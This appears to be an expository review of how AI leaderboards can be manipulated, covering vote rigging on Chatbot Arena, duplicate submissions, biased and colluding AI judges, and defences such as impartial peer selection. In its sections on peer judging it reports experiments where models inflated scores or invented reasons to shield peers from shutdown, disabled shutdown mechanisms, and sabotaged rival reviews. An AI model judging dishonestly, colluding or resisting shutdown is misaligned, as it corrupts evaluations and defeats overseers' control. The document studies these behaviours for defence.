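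Rigging only the matches that include a chosen model is inefficient, because the attacker has to wait for that model to appear. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate attackers who also rigged votes between other models. With 20,000 rigged votes, the chosen models rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker rigged only matches that included them. A model could rise five or six places without appearing in any of the rigged matches.

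The defences tested worked only partly. Suspending people who kept casting the same vote removed most of the gain from the crudest strategy, but an attacker could avoid suspension by varying the votes. Another defence discarded every vote in which a model lost despite having more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, but the better strategies still gained six or seven places.

When other users cast 100,000 honest votes over the same period, the chosen model lost only about one of the places it had gained. Rigged votes count the same whether they come early or late, because a Bradley-Terry fit does not depend on the order of the votes.

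### How a vote or a copy can help a third model

A vote between models B and C can help model A. Suppose each pair of models has received ten votes, with B leading A by 6–4, A leading C by 8–2 and B leading C by 7–3. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry ranking follows total wins.

| | A's wins | B's wins | C's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Two of B's votes against C go to C instead | 12 | 11 | 7 |
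| Honest votes, plus two exact copies of C | 28 | 27 | 15 for each copy |

Switching two votes between B and C puts A first, although A's own results haven't changed. Adding copies of C also puts A first, because A does slightly better against C than B does and each copy counts that advantage again. B still beats A in their own match.

Fleisig and colleagues connect this weakness to the Borda count, an election method that gives candidates points for every rival a voter ranks below them. Some elections in Kiribati use it, and researchers have documented tactical voting and the nomination of extra candidates there. Nauru uses a version that gives most of the weight to a voter's top choices, and the same tactics seem much less effective there.

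Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to test how votes, copies of other models, and prompts chosen to suit a particular model affect AI rankings.

| Method | Amount added | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Rigged votes, recalculating the scores each time | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Rigged votes, using a simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
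| Copies of another model | Up to 10 copies | 15 places |
| Prompts in a favourable language | Up to 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Prompts and copies together | Both of the above | 45 places |

The method with recalculated scores is the closest to football, because the attacker checks the latest standings before each vote. But attackers evidently don't need the standings, since the simple rule ignores them and still moved 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the method with recalculated scores.

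Choosing which prompts to add can change a model's rank even when every vote is honest. Reka Core, for example, rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added matches in Hungarian. Voters had preferred Reka Core's answers in those matches, but Hungarian now made up a far larger share of the votes. Unusual clusters of Hungarian prompts would be easy to remove, but choosing prompts by features such as creativity or mathematical content worked nearly as well, raising models by up to 14 places.

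These are the largest rises. Copies of other models typically raised a model by only one to seven places. Only nine models rose more than ten places when the researchers combined copies with prompts, so the 45-place rise was exceptional. The models easiest to lift with rigged votes tended to sit just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try these attacks on the live site. For their main voting results, they also assumed that the attacker knows which models are answering. Their method for identifying the models was right more than 80 per cent of the time for most open-weight models, but only 40 to 50 per cent of the time for proprietary ones, where chance would give 25 per cent. Huang and colleagues identified models much more accurately, probably because they trained classifiers for particular prompts.

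The effort also grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. If 10,000 votes are needed in a set of 100,000, the same rise would take about 924,000 on Arena's text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes. The smaller leaderboards for particular tasks are much easier targets, and Huang and colleagues' lower figures suggest that new models with close rivals are too.

Some of these effects occur without cheating. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding a whole family of models could move an unrelated model by up to four places. Part of this was probably noise, since removing the same number of votes at random also moved some models.

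Their proposed defence borrows from Nauru's voting system. It ranks the models by head-to-head wins and gives most weight to wins by those near the top, so extra copies of a weak model count for less. A setting controls how far the weights depart from the usual equal weights. At 75 per cent, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

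At a setting of 50 per cent, the largest rise was ten places and the average fell to 2.63, so this looks like a reasonable choice for a leaderboard whose operators care about typical models as well as extreme cases. At 100 per cent, the average rose to 4.39. The new weights also change the honest ranking somewhat, and the researchers haven't yet tested them against other kinds of manipulation.

### Extra copies of a developer's own model

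Developers can also gain by entering copies of their own model. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B to Chatbot Arena without saying they were identical. One scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, and four other models scored between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. But a developer that only cares about its best position can benefit from submitting copies of a model, because noise can place one copy higher than the others.

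*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each copy of a model entered in a leaderboard to a lottery ticket. Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, so that each has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36 per cent. This requires no thrown matches or dishonest votes. The one-third bound on gains from collusion doesn't apply, because it assumes a fixed set of entrants.

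Hays and colleagues simulated what would happen if a developer added copies of its model to Arena, treating Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models rose seven or more places with a single copy. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had received 30 votes or fewer. Scores near the top are also close together. The leading model won only 58 per cent of its matches against the model in 20th place.

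Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, makes each developer rank its own models. If a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers its score to match. For example, if the developer of Aya Vision had ranked the 1,069-point copy above the 1,052-point copy, its best score would be 1,069. If it had ranked them the other way round, both would get 1,052. The developer can't know which copy will be lucky, so entering two gives it no better chance of a high score than entering one.

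This works only if the developer has to decide before the results come in. It removes the advantage of knowing the results before deciding, much as simultaneous kick-offs do in football.

The remedy can give developers a reason to lie when they care about more than one leaderboard. Suppose a company's best model is proprietary and has no realistic chance of coming first overall, but its slightly weaker open-weight model could lead the open-weight list. If the company ranks the two truthfully and the proprietary model scores low through bad luck, the correction can lower the open-weight model's score too. The company might therefore rank the open-weight model first, although it knows this is wrong. Hays and colleagues suggest correcting the scores separately for each leaderboard, which would remove this incentive.

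### The dispute over private testing

Hays and colleagues assume that every copy stays on the leaderboard, but private testing lets a developer publish only its best version. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before the company released Llama 4 in 2025. Google had ten over roughly the same period, and academic labs had none.

How much this helps is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain in its simulations at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new people voted on the released model.

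LMArena has the better argument about identical versions, because a lucky score should disappear once enough new votes arrive. But even a temporary gain of 11 points could matter when the top two models are only seven points apart.

Real versions of a model usually differ, so some of the gain from choosing the best one can last. Singh and colleagues submitted two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. LMArena considers choosing the better variant a benefit, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the public may not get the version that Arena's voters prefer. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to optimise for human preference. LMArena said it would also add the publicly available version.

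The two sides also disagreed about how often Arena showed each company's models. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of matches, compared with 3.3 per cent for a model from the smaller company Reka. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give visitors a better experience.

LMArena accused Singh and colleagues of badly undercounting open models, which it said had 40.9 per cent of the data. It was comparing this with their figure of about 9 per cent, which covered only fully open-source models. They counted open-weight models separately, at 29.7 per cent. The two categories together come to 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

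More appearances also give a developer more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained as much with Arena's human voters. The result does suggest that training on Arena's prompts helps a model with similar ones.

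The closest thing to an order effect in this dispute is the timing of models' removal from matches. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A Bradley-Terry fit can compare models that were never matched through their shared opponents, but the comparison becomes less reliable if the models faced different opponents at different times. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

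Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues wanted every private result published and a limit on private versions, for example three at a time. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 still allows several versions, and Arena shares the private results only with the developer (Arena, 2026). It marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have arrived, which should deal with most of the luck, provided that reports on the launch mention the label.

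## When AI systems judge one another

Voters and developers can distort a ranking without help from the models in it. When the models judge one another, they can distort it too. With three entrants, the model that isn't competing in the last match judges it and decides who wins.

In the two examples below, models A, B and C play a round robin. Every match has a winner, the models are ranked by number of wins, and a lottery with equal odds settles a three-way tie.

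### What a judge can gain for itself

A has beaten B and lost to C, and now judges B against C.

| A's verdict | Wins | A's chance if two go through | A's chance if only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| C wins | C 2, A 1, B 0 | 100% | 0% |
| B wins | One each | 67% | 33% |

If two models advance, A should name C, which guarantees A second place. If only one advances, A should name B, because a three-way tie is A's only remaining chance. Neither choice depends on the quality of the two answers. A acts without a partner, so this is not collusion, even though its verdict helps one of the other two models. When the answers are about equally good, nobody could tell from the verdict that A had a motive.

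A has this choice because it judges last and has its own results by then. If it had won or lost both of its matches, its verdict could not change its own place. Among equally good models, the last judge has one win and one loss half the time.

A new calculation shows how much A gains from the timing if the three models are equally good and the other two judge honestly.

| When A judges | A's chance if two go through | A's chance if only one does |
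|---|---|---|
| At any point, honestly | 67% | 33% |
| First, in its own interest | 67% | 33% |
| Second, in its own interest | 75% | 42% |
| Last, in its own interest | 75% | 42% |

A gains nothing by judging first, because it has no earlier results to use. Judging second helps A as much as judging last. In the second match, the right verdict always improves A's chance by 17 percentage points over the wrong one. In the last match, it improves A's chance by 33 points, but only half the time.

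Having the winner of the first match also play the second, as in the result-dependent order proposed for football, doesn't help, because half the time that model would still judge the last match with one win and one loss. Collecting all three verdicts before announcing any result works better, and is easy when copies of a model can work in parallel. However, a model that could predict its own results could still choose the verdict that benefits it.

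### A pact that works in any order

Now suppose B and C collude. B judges A against C and picks C, and C judges A against B and picks B. A loses both matches, whichever comes first. When A judges B against C, it only decides which of them finishes first. A finishes last, so it is eliminated whether one model goes through or two.

The one-third bound on what a pair can gain assumes that colluders can fix only the match between themselves, so it doesn't apply here, where peer judging lets them fix all the other matches. If A would have beaten both colluders under honest judging, their joint chance of first place rises from 0 to 100 per cent. They don't need to know the standings, because the same two verdicts work whatever the earlier results.

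The pact may not require much trust. Suppose B judges first and names C, which on average doesn't hurt B's own chances if the models are equally good. C then judges A against B. If two models go through, naming B eliminates A and guarantees C a place, while naming A would leave C with an 83 per cent chance, assuming that A judges the last match honestly. C therefore improves its own chances by keeping the pact. If only one model goes through, C does better to break the pact, which gives it a 67 per cent chance of first place, compared with 50 per cent if it names B. The pact is therefore easier to keep when there are two qualifying places, which also cause the trouble in football's groups of three.

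A pair has less power in a larger field. If the organisers pick one idle model at random to judge each match, the chance that B judges a given match between C and another model is 100 per cent with three entrants, 10 per cent with twelve and under 2 per cent with 66. If all the idle models vote, B always has a vote, but it is one among many. In *Agents-as-Peers*, where eleven other models mark each answer from 1 to 10, a judge that consistently marked one rival two points too low would reduce that rival's average by about 0.18. The paper excludes each model's marks for itself, but acknowledges that a model's marks for competitors can still affect its own rank.

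### Bias that has nothing to do with the standings

A change in the standings should change the verdicts of a judge that seeks a higher rank, but not those of a judge that simply prefers a certain kind of answer. Most of the evidence so far concerns judges with such preferences.

Most of the twelve models in *Agents-as-Peers* scored their own answers higher than their peers did, although for several the difference was close to zero or negative. The scores they gave themselves were also less accurate than those from their peers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, peer scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of questions a model answered correctly, compared with 0.54 for self-scores. Revealing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

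The models also wrote the questions, which might have let them favour their own strengths. On average, models scored almost the same on their own questions as on other models' questions, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 points lower. None of this required a model to care about its rank, and the researchers didn't set out to test whether any model cared.

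A judge may also favour other models from its own family. This is hard to measure because that family's answers may simply be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. They first compared how much the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers with how much it supported other families' answers. This measure made Qwen look heavily biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, and Yi look neutral. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so these results could reflect the quality of the answers as well as any bias.

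The researchers then kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62 per cent support, and the other three judges gave them 54 per cent. All four families favoured their own answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The average of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known leaderboard with an AI judge.

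Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Word fragments in related models' answers were about twice as predictable to the judges as those in other answers, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the effect. Still, a preference for familiar text requires no plan, and it would affect the first match as much as the last.

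Some apparent self-preference may instead reflect differences in the quality of the work and the strictness of the judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, so that no model could recognise its own prose. The models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that had used just two adjacent scores for more than four fifths of their marks. With these changes, the average self-preference fell to practically zero.

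By one estimate, nearly 90 per cent of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty about hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) likewise reports large reductions after correcting the measure. On a mathematics test, the figure fell from 29.4 to 4.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 46.6 to 18.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A judge's belief about who wrote a text matters more than who actually wrote it. When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection as the judge's own, it scored about 4.9 on average, compared with 4.5 when they attributed it to another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and it made no difference whether the label was true. A judge can therefore change its scores according to whose work it thinks it is reading, which collusion would require. However, these judges were not being ranked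 themselves, so they had no position to defend.

Information about other models can also change a judge's ratings when the judge has no motive to skew them. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing what six simulated peers had said about the question. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when all the peers it saw were right and lower ratings when all were wrong. Four other judges did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings changed little either way. Each judge's ratings still shifted in the same direction when the researchers excluded answers from the judge's own model family. The judges saw peers' opinions rather than standings, but a model that changed its verdict after seeing the standings might likewise be reacting to the extra text rather than acting to improve its own rank.

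### When judges agree without an agreement

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, he used a standard formula from survey statistics:

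effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (φ = 0) and as one vote if their errors are identical (φ = 1). Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would count as only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

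The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72 per cent of the time, but nine independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which should almost never happen if their errors are independent. The best single judge did as well as the panel on this test and better on two others. On a test where judges chose between two answers, as in a tournament, the panel was again equivalent to about two independent votes.

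Because AI judges can make the same errors, a unanimous verdict is poor evidence either that the winner deserved to win or that the judges colluded. To suspect collusion, organisers would need a pattern that shared errors don't explain, such as two judges that favour each other's answers more than other judges do, and more than they favour similar answers from third parties.

The correlation between judges' votes also makes collusion less effective. Two colluders on a panel can change the result only when the honest votes are nearly even, which happens less often when the honest judges usually agree, even for bad reasons.

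### Judges that protect another model

Some models deliberately give false verdicts, at least in experiments where an honest verdict would harm another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, a model scored twenty of another model's outputs against a benchmark. The researchers had made the outputs bad enough to fail, and a failing score meant the other model would be shut down. In another scenario, the model graded a company's financial results, and an honest grade would again trigger a shutdown.

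The judge learned about its past dealings with a peer, for example from a file or a stored memory, but the prompts never asked it to protect that peer. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that some models raised scores to keep the peer above the threshold, and that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right. The models protected even uncooperative peers, though they protected helpful ones more. The most quoted figure, 99.7 per cent, is how often Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer, so it is weak evidence of how often judges inflate scores.

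Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models did this. Possible explanations include role-play, imitation of the training data and an overly broad idea of harm.

Other researchers repeated the experiments with five of the models and also found that models protect helpful peers more, but did not confirm the size of the effect. Their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model. In a further test, the peer was a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review. The models protected the human about as much as they protected an AI peer, which makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation.

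In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutdowns. Some strategically overrode the instructions, some refused on principle and some complied. Information about a peer also made some models more likely to protect themselves. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 43 per cent of cases with that information and 1 per cent without it.

Protecting a peer is different from seeking a higher rank. The judges in these experiments weren't competing with the models they marked, so generous scores didn't hurt them. If a judge were ranked against those models, a generous score could lower its own position.

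Experimenters could use the first example above to tell the motives apart. A has one win, C has one and B has none. If two models go through, a rank-seeking A names C, while a protective A names B, which is about to be eliminated. A judge with a fixed bias gives the same verdict whatever the standings. If only one model goes through, the test doesn't work, because rank-seeking and protection both favour B. Experimenters could show copies of one model the same pair of answers with different standings and compare the verdicts. No published study appears to have done this. Because judges react to irrelevant context, experimenters would need to vary the standings rather than just reveal or hide them.

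### Competitors who review each other's papers

Scientists already face a similar problem in peer review. At the large AI conferences, authors review competing authors' papers, and computer-science conferences have reported rings of reviewers who favour each other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences that also use review scores or past acceptances to decide who may submit more papers or become a reviewer. The simulated reviewers could sabotage a rival's paper by marking it two levels too low, or collude by giving an ally's paper the top score.

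Most of the simulations used numerical agents that calculated which option would win them the most acceptances. Collusion mainly changed which papers were accepted, while sabotage mainly made scores a worse guide to quality. For every 1 per cent of reviews that were collusive, about 4.4 per cent of the accepted list changed, compared with 0.7 per cent for sabotage.

A reviewer who sabotages a paper alone gains little, because the freed place most likely goes to a stranger's paper. A ring of colluding reviewers gains more, because any of its members might get the place. In a three-model ranking, by contrast, the judge can predict exactly which model will benefit.

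The agents sabotaged about 10 per cent of the time when the submission limit was fixed, but 61 per cent of the time when the limit rose and fell with past scores. Peer-judged rankings that give higher-placed models more weight as judges, as *Decentralized Arena* does, could create a similar incentive.

How far a ring can reach depends on how the conference assigns reviewers. Suppose each paper has R reviewers, its author has m allies, and there are A reviewers in the pool. The expected number of allies among the paper's reviewers is

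E = R × m / (A − 1)

With four reviewers per paper, a ring of 20 in a pool of 10,000 gives an expected number of allied reviewers per paper of E = 4 × 19 / 9,999, or about 0.008. Random assignment rarely gives a paper to an ally, and collusion got 0.24 per cent of the ring's papers accepted. But conferences often let reviewers bid for the papers they want. When the simulated conference granted 30 per cent of allies' bids, that share rose to 71 per cent, and making the pool larger no longer helped.

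Li and colleagues then replaced the numerical agents with language models in a conference of fifty, with two rings of five. Each model received the rules, the payoffs and, where it could sabotage a rival, an explicit option to do so. These are the shares of such chances that reviewers took when the submission limit was fixed:

| Reviewers | Ring members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, ring shares a goal | 75% | 12% |
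| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, members count only their own papers | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, ring shares a goal | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash, members count only their own papers | 26% | 15% |
| Numerical agents, members count only their own papers | 14% | 17% |

Language models in a ring sabotaged outsiders more often than other reviewers did, even when they no longer had a reason to help the ring. Numerical agents in the same position did not, so the extra sabotage seems to come from belonging to a group rather than from calculation. The models also kept their pacts, giving allies the top score in at least 83 per cent of cases.

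This is the best evidence so far that language models will mark down competitors. Even models outside the rings did so in more than a tenth of cases. But the researchers offered sabotage as an option and explained its benefits, so the results show that models will accept the idea, not that they would come up with it themselves. The reviews also took place in rounds with no last match, and the researchers did not vary the order.

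### Changing who judges

The simplest way to avoid self-interested judging is to use a judge that isn't in the ranking. Such a judge has no rank of its own at stake and has received no favourable verdicts to return. It may still belong to the same model family as some entrants, though. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing the mix of families on the judging panel altered 18.5 per cent of the results, compared with a balanced panel. Organisers should therefore balance the families on the panel or exclude judges from the same family as either entrant in a match.

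Adding more outside judges helps much less than one would hope. Kohli found that five judges provided 90 per cent of the independence of nine, and that cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent judging. Giving judges the correct answer, where there is one, helps more. In Guerra and colleagues' tests, judges rated correct answers 1.6 points above wrong ones on a five-point scale when they relied on their own knowledge, and 3.3 points above when they were given the correct answer. Having the answer also makes it harder for a dishonest judge to pass off a biased score as a mistake.

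Hiding the authors' names from the judge is easy, but its effect on ordinary bias seems small. In medical question-answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing the names reduced self-preference slightly, by about 8 per cent. This seems inconsistent with the strong effect of labels on story selections. Perhaps a judge that can read an answer's prose already responds to its style, so a name adds little, whereas a judge given a bare list of ingredients has only the label to go on.

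Rewriting answers hides their authorship better than removing names does. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) changed superficial features such as word choice, and judges then chose their own wrong answers over other models' correct ones less often. Some self-preference remained because a judge can still recognise an answer by the opinion in it. Removing it completely would require a judge whose decisions were unrelated to what it believed to be correct, which would defeat the purpose of having a judge.

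Hiding the models' names does more against collusion, but colluding models could still identify each other by agreeing on a signal, as the Southampton programs did. An unusual phrase would be enough. Having a neutral model reword every answer would remove many such signals, but it might change the answers' quality.

The most thorough remedy for self-interest changes which models judge which matches. Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov (2020), in *PeerNomination*, call a method of selection impartial if no participant can affect its own chance of being selected. Simply choosing the entrants with the highest marks from their peers is not impartial, because one that is about to miss out can mark down those above it. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) describes a method that is:

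1. Divide the entrants into groups.
2. Fix in advance how many places each group gets.
3. Let only entrants outside a group judge its members.

With four models, A and B could form one group and C and D the other, with each group getting one place. C and D judge A against B, and A and B judge C against D. A's judgments of C and D can't affect whether A beats B, so A no longer gains by judging falsely, no matter when it judges. The method needs at least four entrants, and it is no longer a full round robin because A and B never face C or D.

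It also loses some accuracy. If A and B are the two best models, one of them misses out. The same paper explores a more flexible way to share out the places, based on an economic method in which each participant divides a dollar among the others, so that nobody's division affects their own share. *PeerNomination* uses no fixed groups and, according to Mattei and colleagues, selects more accurately than earlier methods. Some loss is unavoidable, at least when choosing a single winner. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) proves that if everyone must nominate somebody, no impartial method can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than three quarters of the most popular candidate's nominations.

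Partitioning solves the problem in the first example but not the one in the second. If B and C collude across the two groups, C can still name B over A while B names C over D. Under an impartial method, B's judgments cannot affect its own result, so B neither gains nor loses by judging dishonestly, and even a small favour in return would make the pact worthwhile. *Optimal Impartial Selection* states that an impartial method guarantees honesty only among participants who care about their own selection and not about anyone else's.

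A developer's models are obvious potential colluders, and organisers can deal with this by putting them all in the same group. The models would then compete for the same places and have no say in who gets them. Companies could still make pacts with each other, but assigning judges at random makes these harder to carry out in a large field, provided that models can't choose which matches to judge. Olckers and Walsh (2024) point out in their survey of peer mechanisms that organisers can also combine impartial methods with rewards for truthful reports. B would then risk losing a reward by lying.

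## What adaptive pairing fixes and what it opens

Even with better judges, the organisers of a large leaderboard must still choose which models to compare, because they can't collect enough votes to compare every pair often. Nine models make 36 pairs. The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard make 90,951, so its 9.2 million votes, spread evenly, would come to only about 100 per pair. Leaderboards for particular subjects have even fewer votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, note that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29 within the margins of error.

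Some matches also give more information than others. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a match gives about the gap between two entrants is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 for one the favourite has a 95 per cent chance of winning, so an even match gives about as much information as five of the lopsided ones. Adaptive pairing uses the results so far to find the even matches.

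Evaluators may also care more about the top of the table than the bottom. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing the next model to evaluate with probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader is ten times as likely to be chosen as the model in tenth place. The method scores models one at a time, but the same reasoning applies to pairs.

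### Sampling the most uncertain pairs

A simple rule is to give each pair a weight of one divided by the gap between the two models' current scores. Models 10 points apart then meet ten times as often as models 100 points apart. A rule that Arena described in 2024 also takes account of how many votes each pair already has:

weight = √(p(1 − p)/n) − √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes for the pair and p is the share that one of the models has won. The weight measures how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that share. When p is 0.5, a pair with 10 votes gets about 30 times the weight of a pair with 100. How evenly matched the models are matters much less. If one model wins 90 per cent of the time, the pair still gets 60 per cent of the weight of an even pair with the same number of votes. In practice, the rule mostly evens out the number of votes across pairs.

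Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, studied such rules for marking school essays, where teachers pick the better of two. In simulations, choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best, except when the teachers' choices were very noisy. They also cite earlier warnings that adaptive pairing can make a ranking look more reliable than it is.

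Some of the choices need to stay random, because an entrant that is unlucky early on might otherwise never get enough comparisons to recover. Jayasinghe and colleagues rely on random choices to prove that their scores converge on the true ones, and Zouhar and colleagues prove a similar result for any rule that keeps every model's chance of selection at or above a fixed minimum.

### How a Swiss scheduler works

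Swiss pairing matches entrants with similar records. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, used it to rank nine language models by the jokes they wrote, with another language model judging which of two jokes was funnier. Their scheduler works like this:

1. Sort the models by a temporary score.
2. Take the highest-scoring model that has no partner yet. Pair it with the free model closest to it in score, preferring one it has seldom met.
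3. If there is no suitable partner, use the free model it has met least.
4. Repeat until fewer than two models are free. With nine models, one sits out each round.
5. Have the judge compare the paired models' jokes, then update the temporary scores and the record of who has met whom.
6. Start another round, unless the budget for comparisons has run out.

The temporary scores only decide who meets whom. After the last match, the organisers discard these scores and fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once. An error in a temporary score can therefore waste a comparison, but it doesn't directly affect the final ranking.

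To see how many comparisons they could save, Ajayi and Mitra ranked the models separately with two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

| Schedule | Comparisons per prompt | Average agreement between judges (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Full round robin | 36 | 0.889 |
| Three Swiss rounds | 12 | 0.861 |
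| Two Swiss rounds | 8 | 0.806 |

A τ of 0.889 means the judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs the same way. Three rounds come close to this level of agreement with a third of the comparisons, and Ajayi and Mitra recommend them when a full round robin would be too expensive.

Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee the ranking is right. On one of the two prompt sets, the judges agreed perfectly after two rounds, yet both put the specialist model HumorGen-7B sixth, while the full round robins had put it third and fourth. This may be because both judges marked matches from the same schedule, so a poor choice of opponents would have affected both rankings.

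On the other set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second after two rounds although it had won only 45 per cent of its matches, and Kimi K2 ranked fourth with 69 per cent. The fit presumably raised Gemini's rating because its opponents were stronger. This adjustment seems to have been too large, since Kimi won more often than Gemini in the full round robin and finished above it. With few comparisons, a model's rank can depend a good deal on which opponents it happened to face.

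*PsychePass* reports a similar reduction in pairings for models that act as counsellors. Twelve models played four Swiss rounds, for a total of 24 pairings per simulated client instead of the 66 in a round robin. In a separate test with six models, each took part in 600 comparisons under the Swiss system and 1,000 in a round robin. The Swiss scores settled about twice as fast, and the final scores did not differ significantly between the two systems.

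### Losing early to meet weaker opponents

Under adaptive pairing, nobody knows far in advance which match will come last or which entrant will be idle. This removes the main weakness of a fixed order in a group of three. But a Swiss tournament still has a last round, and two players who know the standings by then may find a result that suits them both.

Adaptive pairing also gives entrants a new reason to lose, because each result affects whom they meet later. Suppose four teams, A, B, C and D from strongest to weakest, play two rounds. The winners of the first round meet in the second, and so do the losers. Goal difference separates teams with the same number of wins.

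| | B tries to win | B loses to C on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First round | A beats D 3–0, B beats C 1–0 | A beats D 3–0, C beats B 1–0 |
| Second round | A beats B 3–0, C beats D 3–0 | A beats C 3–0, B beats D 3–0 |
| Goal difference of the teams with one win | C +2, B −2 | B +2, C −2 |
| Final order | A, C, B, D | A, B, C, D |

B finishes with one win either way, but by losing first it avoids A and meets D instead. If two teams advance, B takes C's place. This isn't collusion, because C does nothing wrong and is harmed by the result.

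The trick works because goal difference counts three goals against D the same as three against A. It would fail with a third round, since every team would then have met every other and the deliberate loss would leave B with fewer wins than C. It also fails under a Bradley-Terry fit, at least when the model is accurate and each match has many prompts. Suppose A, B, C and D have strengths of 8, 2, 1 and 1/4, and B lowers its share of wins against C from two thirds to one third. By a hand calculation, the fit then gives B about a 35 per cent chance of beating C and ranks C second. Beating D doesn't make up for this, because the fit accounts for D's weakness.

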